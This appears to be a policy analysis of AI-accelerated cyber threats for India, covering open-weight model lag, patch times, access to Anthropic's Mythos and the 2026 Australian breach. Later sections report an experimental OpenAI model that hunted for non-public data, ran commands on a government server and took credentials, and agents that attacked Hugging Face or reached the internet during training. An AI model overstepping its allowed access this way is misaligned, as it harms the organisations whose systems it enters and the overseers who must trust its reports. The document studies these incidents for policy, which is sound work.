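Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Replacing old computer systems can take years. Suppose a state government needs two years to replace the servers in its district hospitals. If the hacking tasks that the best models can complete keep doubling in length every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated early this year, they will be about 34 times longer by the end of those two years. At half that speed, they would be about six times longer, so the hospitals would face much weaker attackers with the same new servers.

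Delay could also help because a program has a limited number of flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) draws on a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. When both sides search only a little, a flaw the attacker finds is probably one the defender missed, but when both search a lot, the defender may have fixed nearly everything. With a slower frontier, the best models would stay at each level of skill for longer, so defenders would have more time to find everything a model at that level can find. This works better for the software in a scanner, which rarely changes, than for a banking app that gets new code every week.

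### The case that it does not

A slowdown would not take away tools that are already public. Anyone can already download a model that is good enough to attack a weak network. The criminals who robbed Indian lenders this autumn used public tools, and Kimi K3 can occasionally take over a whole simulated company network without help.

Open-weight models may also keep improving while closed labs slow down. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American labs were slowing releases because of security risks, while Chinese labs were pressing ahead and tuning their open-weight models for security tasks. The same week, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

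These are good objections, but they apply to different organisations and different slowdowns. If today's models are already good enough to rob a lender, delaying future models does not help it. A hospital with decent basic security might gain a lot, but only if the slowdown covers the models its attackers use.

### A model of the exposed period

Let defenders get a new attack skill at time t1, perhaps through a closed model that they use to search their own systems for flaws. Let a model that anyone can run match that skill at t2, and let repairs take R months from t1. Then

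exposed period = R − (t2 − t1), or zero if that is negative

As an illustration, if repairs take 12 months and open-weight models are 8 months behind the frontier, attackers have 4 months to exploit the weakness. If defenders get access 5 months late, their head start shrinks from 8 months to 3, and the exposed period grows to 9 months.

Now suppose closed labs reach a new level of attack skill every 4 months, so open-weight models are two levels behind. The table shows when each kind of model reaches the next level and how long an organisation is then exposed.

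| Scenario | Closed models | Open-weight models | Exposed period | Exposed period with access 5 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | month 4 | month 12 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Closed labs at half speed, open-weight makers unaffected | month 8 | month 12 | 8 months | 13 months |
| Closed labs at half speed, open-weight makers still 8 months behind | month 8 | month 16 | 4 months | 9 months |
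| Everyone at half speed | month 8 | month 24 | none | 1 month |

If only the closed labs slow down, attackers with open-weight models get the skill at the same time as before, but defenders get it four months later. At the next level, open-weight models would catch up, leaving defenders no head start. If everyone slows down, makers of open-weight models need 16 months rather than 8 to close the same two-level gap, which is long enough for the repairs.

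If every lab instead paused for six months and then resumed at its old speed, closed and open-weight models would both reach the next level six months later, and the exposed period would still be 4 months. But defenders would have six more months to prepare for any skill that closed models already have and open-weight models do not. In this example, that would be enough to finish those repairs in time.

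The formula applies only when repairs cannot start before t1, as with flaws that only a new model can find. But a hospital can change its default passwords and divide up its network today. For known weaknesses like these, only t2 matters. If the hospital needs 24 months to fix them and an open-weight model can exploit them at month 12, it is exposed for 12 months. Slowing everyone reduces that to zero, but slowing only the closed labs doesn't change it unless the open-weight makers slow down too.

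The formula also leaves out attackers who trick closed models into helping them, as the spies in Anthropic's case did. A slowdown at closed labs would delay those attackers too.

### How far open-weight models lag

In July, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, which it calls "preparation time" for defenders. The range partly reflects the type of test. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack. America's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

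The lag has not shrunk noticeably since then. *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found in October that GLM-5.3, the successor, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Epoch AI puts the average lag across all abilities since January at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones, perhaps because developers can train for a test they have seen.

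Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate for hacking overall, but the gap may be much smaller for some skills. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both at turning flaws into working attacks. An organisation with old, unpatched software can expect little head start against a model this good at finding known flaws.

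Whether the lag would persist if the closed labs slowed down depends on how the open-weight makers keep up. If they rely mainly on distillation, they would slow down too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes other reasons for their progress. Chinese labs concentrate on fewer abilities (Z.ai's main models have handled only text), and China has a growing industry that supplies training data. Both would continue if the closed labs slowed down. The result would probably fall between the two closed-lab rows in the table, with the exposed period staying the same or growing.

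### How long repairs take

Banks patch software flaws faster than most organisations, but still slowly. In *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), the ratings agency Moody's used internet scans of about 9,500 companies and public bodies to study flaws that CISA lists because attackers have already used them. Half of these flaws were still visible after 87 days, and more than a quarter of the organisations had one that stayed open for over a year. Fewer than a third of banks had such a flaw open for at least 45 days in a typical month of 2025, and Moody's attributes their faster patching partly to strict supervision.

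Verizon, an American telecoms company, found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) also reports that these organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so they do not show how well these organisations cope with it.

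Hospitals are slower. According to SecurityBrief UK, they took a median of 58 days to fix a serious flaw that security testers had found, and they fixed only 57.4% of such flaws. The median presumably leaves out the rest. A typical hospital policy allows 30 days, according to *Healthcare’s 30-day patch policy may already be obsolete* (Weiss, 2026). In 2025, the median time between the publication of a serious flaw and its appearance on CISA's list was five days.

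Utilities have low exposure in the Moody's data, about the same as banks, but mainly because few of their machines face the internet. They are slow to install fixes because engineers must test each update and wait for a maintenance window, according to SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*. ITPro's *Vulnerability management complexity is leaving enterprises at serious risk* cites an average of 876 days for utilities to close critical flaws on medium-sized sites. The figure comes from Black Duck, which sells software testing, and is so far above the other estimates that it probably describes the worst cases better than the ordinary ones.

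These figures come mostly from large organisations or rich countries. *The Vulnerability Velocity* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that firms in emerging markets are more exposed, often because they lack security specialists. If attackers are already using a flaw in an internet-facing system, India's CERT-In wants organisations to deal with it within 12 hours where feasible. It wants them to deal with other high-severity flaws within five days. The 87 days in the Moody's data is about 170 times as long as the 12-hour target, which a small lender is unlikely to meet soon.

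A bank that needs three months to install a fix would finish within a six-month head start. But someone must first find the flaw and write the fix, and publishing the fix can end the head start early, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 did this with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks for six releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each.

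Anthropic studied 18 such fixes and found that a median of 19 days passed before users received the update, which is fast for the industry. The attacker in these cases does not need a model that can discover the flaw. An organisation is therefore exposed from the day the fix becomes public until it installs the fix, no matter how far behind open-weight models are at discovering flaws.

Better models for defenders therefore also create work for organisations that are slow to patch. Notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Epoch AI (2026). If closed labs slowed down, a hospital technician might have fewer fixes to install. But the undiscovered flaws would remain, and an attacker with an open-weight model might find them first.

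### Organisations that repair only after an attack

Murphy and Stone wrote about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. There are many of them even in rich countries. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Their argument runs:

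1. While skilled attackers were scarce, the managers of weakly defended organisations had little reason to spend money on security.
2. Cheap AI attacks remove that protection.
3. AI also helps defenders, but each organisation has to fit the new tools to its own mix of old systems, which can take months or years.
4. Most will start spending only after a damaging attack, when many other victims are trying to hire the same few specialists.

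The last step matters most to the debate over pace. If a hospital starts its repairs only after an attack, it does not use its head start, and a slower frontier would postpone the damage without reducing it.

Years before the American credit agency Equifax suffered a data breach in 2017, an audit found eight deficiencies in how it installed fixes, and the company did not carry out the audit's recommendations. In March 2017 the US government alerted it to a serious flaw in its web software. Staff patched most systems within days but missed one old application. Intruders got in through it in May, stayed until the end of July and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits, which is far more than most Indian district hospitals have.

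This is a persuasive account of how organisations behave when nobody forces them to act, but governments can force them. The Reserve Bank of India's new security rules, for example, apply even to lenders that have never been attacked. Murphy and Stone propose that governments subsidise security audits for small organisations and let consumers sue companies that lose their data through carelessness. Indian state governments own most of the electricity distributors and many hospitals, so they could order the work and pay for it themselves, and India will gain little from a slowdown unless they do.

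### Agents that labs have not released

Because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, Woodward and Rogoyski criticise regulators for concentrating on the terms of public release.

The lab's own agent has the skill before t1. If it escapes three months before defenders outside the lab get an equally capable model, and repairs take 12 months, the defenders will finish 15 months after the escape. A limit on release could make this worse, because the lab might use the model internally for longer while outside defenders had nothing comparable. However, an escape is an occasional accident, whereas criminals with an open-weight model can attack every day.

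A limit on training could delay the dangerous skill and give the lab time to improve its containment, but only if it took effect before the skill appeared. That is difficult to arrange because skills can appear earlier than expected. AISI, for example, wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test. Slower training would also not correct set-up errors like Anthropic's, which could cause an accident with a model a lab already has. Strict rules for isolating tests would reduce this risk more directly, and labs could follow them without slowing training. India has good reason to ask for such rules, because agents under test have already entered the systems of Indian organisations.

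### Which slowdowns would help India

India would benefit most from a slowdown that covered the makers of open-weight models as well as the closed labs. If everyone worked at half speed, open-weight models that trail closed ones by six months would trail by about 12. Assuming Indian defenders had access to closed models from the start, a bank that repairs a new flaw in three months would gain nothing from the longer lag, because it already finishes in time. A hospital group that needs 12 months would go from six months of exposure to none, and a power company that needs 36 months would go from 30 months to 24. But Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, and neither Beijing nor Washington has promised to slow down.

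Slowing training only at the closed labs would reduce the risk from their unreleased agents but do little about criminals who use open-weight models. It could help those criminals by delaying the models that defenders use. The US government's voluntary security review has a similar gap. It covers certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

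Makers of open-weight models could also keep training at full speed but wait longer before publishing the weights. This would delay t2 without changing t1, and a six-month wait would double the current head start. Z.ai took a small step in this direction in August, when it gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, but by mid-October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model.

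The drawback is that defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The AI safety specialist Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The data on patching support Papadatos, at least for hospitals. But if Indian defenders cannot use the closed models, they get the skill from an open-weight model on the same day as their attackers. Delaying the release would then give them no head start on newly discovered flaws, only more time to fix the weaknesses they already know about.

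The worst policy for India would be a limit on the release of closed models that also denied Indian defenders access to them. Criminals could still use each new open-weight model, the labs could still have accidents with their own agents, and Indian banks and hospitals would wait longer for the tools to find their security flaws.

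## Who gets the strongest models for defence

An AI model that can help a thief find a flaw in a bank's software can also help the bank find it, and whoever searches first has a head start. In July 2025, a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski, the developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it.

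A country can benefit from the strongest models without having access to them. When Microsoft uses one to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lucknow gets the repair in an ordinary update. But Microsoft will not search the software that a company in Pune wrote for cooperative banks. Someone in India has to do that, and how much they find depends partly on which model they can use.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

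Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not release it to the public. The company feared that the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic instead offered the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not a partner, called the head start for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. That is fair for software that everyone shares,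 but the head start does less for a company whose own code none of these organisations will check.

Within ten days, the Indian payment companies One97 (which runs the Paytm app), Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked Anthropic for early access to its Mythos model, according to Business Standard's *Nervous Indian fintech firms push Anthropic for early access to Mythos*. Anthropic asked One97 what it would do with the model.

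Manikandan and Gopakumar reported for Reuters on 22 April that the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, and a few banks also wanted early access. They described two obstacles. Anthropic kept Mythos on tightly controlled servers in the United States, and a 2018 Reserve Bank rule requires payment companies to store transaction data only in India. The rule looks like the smaller obstacle, because a bank could let the model read its code, or attack a copy of its system filled with invented customers, without sending real transaction data abroad.

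By the end of April the Indian government was negotiating with both Washington and Anthropic for early access to Mythos (Kumar, 2026, *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*). In May the programme still included no Indian company, and the government wanted Anthropic to host its models in India (Outlook Business, *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*).

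On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including operators of power, water and health services. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It also says hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools, while the programme had room for about 200. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

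### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic later tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, and found they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but if it is right, the order took a tool away from defenders and did very little to limit attackers.

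The order applied to foreign citizens, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order would have covered an Indian citizen using Fable as a programmer at a bank in Chicago, even though she lives in the United States. It even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the programmer in Chicago and wrongly blocked an American working in Mumbai. Customers who reached the models through big cloud companies also lost access, Woodward and Rogoyski note, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier.

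### A novel use of export law

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. This is much quicker than writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, sets out the two powers that the letter relied on:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
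- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get the item.

Both powers are open to challenge. The first depends on whether using a model counts as exporting it. When someone in Mumbai sends Fable a question, the model stays on its server and only the answer is sent back. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not allow this. The second power concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner.

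An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted it after 18 days, so a court may never have to decide whether it was legal.

### How access came back

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list had more than 100 names, according to a Reuters report cited in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models* (Financial Express). Anthropic said that those whose access it restored were US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July.

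Fable's return did little for anyone who wanted to search for security flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safeguards block requests that could help either an attacker or a defender, such as finding vulnerabilities, and an older model answers instead. Indian programmers got a good coding assistant back, but a bank that wanted to test its own defences with Anthropic's best model still needed Mythos. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

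The government lifted the licence requirement within three weeks. But Lutnick's letter reserved the right to bring it back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports. Those commitments included working with the government on future model releases. OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request. Altman accepted the need for testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

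### What India has been able to use

Reports differ on whether India had access to Mythos in the summer. On 6 June the news agency PTI cited unnamed sources who said that fewer than ten Indian organisations, some of them government agencies, had secured access (Rediff, *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity*, 2026). The sources did not name the organisations, so it is unclear whether the payments corporation was among them. But on 13 July Krishnan, of the IT ministry, said that the government was still negotiating and that American export restrictions remained a hurdle.

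The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had selected the Indian organisations in June, but most of them could not yet use the model. New partners first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and the American order came ten days after the expansion. Krishnan was also speaking for the government, so a private company could have had access when he said this.

CERT-In had meanwhile set up what officials called a "war room", where staff used other models to find and fix flaws. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a report by the agency IANS, gives an estimate that these models had 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. By November the figure for CERT-In's alternatives was 80 to 85%, according to Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी*. Neither report explains how officials measured this. If the later figure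 means that the substitutes find 80 to 85 of every 100 flaws Mythos would find, an attacker with a model as good as Mythos could still find the other 15 to 20, and may need only one of them to break in.

*Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reported that Anthropic's ordinary Claude models became available from Amazon's data centres in India in August. The payments corporation is building its own AI platform on Claude, according to Anthropic's head in India (*NPCI building AI platform on Claude to drive wider enterprise adoption*, The Tribune, 2026). Hosting the models in India helps companies that must keep data in the country. It would not have protected their access in June, because Anthropic would have had to switch off a model in Mumbai just as it did one in Virginia.

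CERT-In finally had access to Mythos by November. An official told The Indian Express (*Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*) that the agency is running small experiments on limited data, because it does not want to expose sensitive government and infrastructure data to a model on servers it does not control. The caution makes sense, because a thorough search of India's payment software would produce a list of its weaknesses, stored on a foreign company's computers. The newspaper also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping America's National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations.

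CERT-In therefore got the model six to seven months after the launch partners did. If open-weight models took their usual six months or so to match the skills Mythos introduced, the delay used up most or all of the head start on flaws in India's own software, except for those the substitutes had already found.

### Whether dependence makes governments quieter

A government that relies on American models for its defence may hesitate to annoy Washington. India, for example, may have a reason to avoid joint demands for restraint, because the United States could withdraw Mythos from CERT-In with a letter. But the June order may also have shown many governments that they had the same problem and given them a reason to organise.

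India's behaviour fits the first reading but is weak evidence for it. India kept asking for access and signed neither the Call for Control in September nor the Paris Call in November. But it had been asking since April, well before the order, and its requests did not noticeably change afterwards, so it might have behaved the same way if the United States had never cut anyone off.

Evidence from other dependent countries counts against the first reading. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for its AI partnership with the United States. It still signed the Call for Control, as did Australia and Singapore, and Washington does not seem to have punished any of them. This is weak evidence, however, because signing committed them to nothing. These governments might find it harder to make a demand that would cost American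 labs money.

The British case is more suggestive. Britain stayed out of the Call in September, regained early access to American models for its AI Security Institute in October, and signed the weaker Paris Call in November. A government protecting its access might act this way, but the American labs also signed the Paris Call, which made it easy to support.

The second reading also has some support. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the order, President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In November he hosted the Paris meeting. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to persuade Europe, a close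 ally, to build its own system, Galileo. But Galileo only began offering services in 2016, and a country worried about hackers can't wait that long.

The autumn's joint statements are poor evidence that the June order brought governments together. The Call for Control does not mention guaranteed access to the models, and its demands on testing and incident reports look more like a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened three weeks after Fable's return. Governments have mostly acted separately on access. India negotiated on its own for Mythos, encouraged local hosting and tested substitutes to avoid depending on one supplier. In August, Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* used the June order to argue for Indian models, also a plan for one country.

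The order is also weak evidence of whether Washington would cut off a country for supporting restraint, because it was not aimed at any government's diplomacy and it affected American companies too. An earlier rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, is more relevant. It sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips and model files, with 18 close allies, but not India, in the top tier. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect, but a future government could use such tiers to reward and punish countries.

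### What the remedies cost and what they miss

Woodward and Rogoyski think that almost no country outside the United States and China can realistically train its own frontier models. They recommend combining cheaper protections, though their cost estimates are rough.

| Remedy | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to foreign models | Mainly political concessions | The foreign government can break its promise in an emergency |
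| Computers at home to run models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The best closed models, unless their makers agree to install them |
| Open-weight models | Free to download, but they need those computers | Attackers with better models, and future versions that nobody publishes |
| Regional computing shared by several countries | From one supercomputer to the 200 billion euros the EU hopes to mobilise | Dependence on imported chips |
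| Basic security | Varies with the age and number of systems | Flaws that nobody has found yet |

On access, they want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, and exceptions for allies. The United States is unlikely to give up its power to act in an emergency, but a narrower promise might be enough. Anthropic cut everyone off in June because it had no quick way to identify permitted users. If CERT-In, the payments corporation and the grid operators were already on an approved list, Anthropic could keep them connected while it cut off others. Lutnick's exemption of 26 June was such a list, but it took two weeks to produce and seems to have included only American organisations. India should therefore ask for its organisations to be listed before the next emergency.

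India also has enough chips to run a strong open-weight model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, and India's subsidised pool has more than 45,000, though not all of them would be suitable. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the model files themselves and practise switching to the model, because access through a foreign hosting service can end as suddenly as access to a closed model. Running the model in India would also solve CERT-In's privacy problem, since its staff could search sensitive code without sending it abroad.

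The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so relying on them creates another dependence, this time on China. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already released as open source and promises simplified licensing for open-source exports. India could therefore keep Kimi K3, but Beijing would have a say over whether the next version was released. The draft also covers deploying restricted models overseas, so a Chinese company might need a licence to install an unpublished model in an Indian data centre.

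In July there were reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral replied that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. If Washington adopted such limits and pressed its partners to follow, India could need American consent to use both closed models and the Chinese models it might use instead.

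Small countries could afford more computing power by sharing it with their neighbours. Sharing would help India less, because it already has enough chips to run existing models and would still have to import the next generation.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect spending on basic security to buy more protection today than the same amount spent on training models, and the difference is probably large for India. Ten million dollars would be a small budget for running models at a national centre, but if a network technician costs 6,000 dollars a year, it would pay for one in each of India's nearly 800 districts for about two years. Those technicians could change default passwords, separate scanners from office computers and install fixes, even if a foreign government switched off every model India uses. They would not find a new flaw in a bank's own software, so CERT-In still needs a good model.

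## What laws and protests outside the United States and China have changed

By the summer of 2026, when India was negotiating for access to Mythos, an American frontier model had already broken into an Australian government system. Australia protested publicly and promised a law, and OpenAI apologised and changed how it trains its models. OpenAI made some of these changes before the Australian government knew about the break-in, so Australia's response can't have caused all of them.

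### A question about skin medicines

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the usual safeguards. It gave the model research questions like those users ask, including how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

The model had trouble finding the answer. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

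Nobody has found evidence that the model read any patient's records, but OpenAI's account of what it did read has changed. In its first email to the government, the company said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In a statement on 28 September, it said the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics" and written files to the server (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

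The government and OpenAI also gave different accounts of the model's visits to three other Australian sites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called these visits "entirely normal" and said the model had obtained only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI said its agents had used an exposed access key at the Victorian health department, and it could not say how much of what they retrieved was meant to be public. It also said a crime statistics site in New South Wales had returned configuration details and logs. Marles was probably repeating what the government knew at the time, which suggests how much the government depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened.

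### Eighty-three days

The break-in took place at about four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days because it mixes American and Australian dates.

OpenAI did not notice the break-in for about the first 54 days of that delay. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of earlier runs, but OpenAI did not tell Australia for another 29 days. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met Altman about a week before the email.

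The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an address for public tips, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of it nine days after the email, and he told the public on 24 September. He said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

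A law requiring labs to report incidents promptly could have removed most of the 29 days, but not the first 54, because a reporting deadline normally starts when somebody notices the incident. A government would have to require labs to monitor their agents during training to shorten those 54 days.

### What Australia did next

The Australian government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

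Albanese also promised a regulator that could evaluate models independently, impose significant penalties, and oversee security controls during development and deployment. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that a bill planned for 2027 will include these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary.

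Officials are also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI model. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. If an employee or agent of a company bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under an AI version of the offence, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the lab intended a break-in, and the lab would have to show that it had taken proper precautions.

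OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the break-in had not violated any current law. No court has considered the case, so the police statement alone does not establish that the break-in was lawful. But Australian computer offences generally require intent, which would be hard to prove against a company if its model did something the company had not asked for.

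By early December, Australia had an apology, accepted recommendations and almost 100 pages of released correspondence, but no new law. Albanese had said national AI standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must notify the government.

### Whether Australia caused OpenAI's changes

OpenAI has confirmed on its own pages that it paused some training and restricted its models' internet access. Readers can use the dates to test how much of this was a response to Australia.

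| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare portal |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI halts some work that could reach the internet |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare break-in |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and tightened network controls |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
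| 20 September | A model in training reaches the internet through a misconfigured server |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the Medicare break-in public |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses incidents at US government sites and, hours later, a second pause |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises to Australia |
| 1 October | OpenAI restarts frontier training |

Australian pressure cannot have caused OpenAI's first pause, because Australia did not yet know about the Medicare break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its Astra model might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement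 learning run was still on hold when it published the page. The page does not mention Australia, although OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in six days earlier.

The second pause is harder to explain. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) dates the decision to 25 September, a day after Albanese's announcement but hours after the disclosures about American agencies. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) instead attributes the pause to the misconfigured server on 20 September and says it lasted almost two weeks. If training resumed on 1 October, a pause that long must have begun around 20 September, before the Australian public knew anything. Australia may have complained privately by then, since the prime minister's office had just been told.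 But OpenAI had sufficient reason to pause without Australian pressure, because one of its models had again reached the internet when it should not have been able to.

In October OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without live internet access, having them practise on a stored copy of web pages instead. In Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company cites the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security as its reasons. It had already listed a block on live internet access among the changes in its apology to Australia, so the Australian case may have added to the pressure. But OpenAI probably would not have made such an expensive change over one statistics portal without the Hugging Face attack and the September escape.

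Australia probably had more effect on how OpenAI deals with governments. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that the company should have handled its response better and offers to work with Australia on how developers disclose such incidents. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then apologised to a parliamentary committee. India may have benefited from Australia's reaction. CERT-In was able to warn in mid-October that agents had entered Indian organisations because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents, and both companies had just seen how angry a government could become about being told late.

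### Twenty rulebooks, mostly voluntary

Most countries in Australia's position have few rules that bind a frontier lab. In their mapping of twenty AI middle powers, Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they collected on general-purpose AI impose legal obligations. The rest are guidelines, strategies and other texts that a company can ignore without breaking the law.

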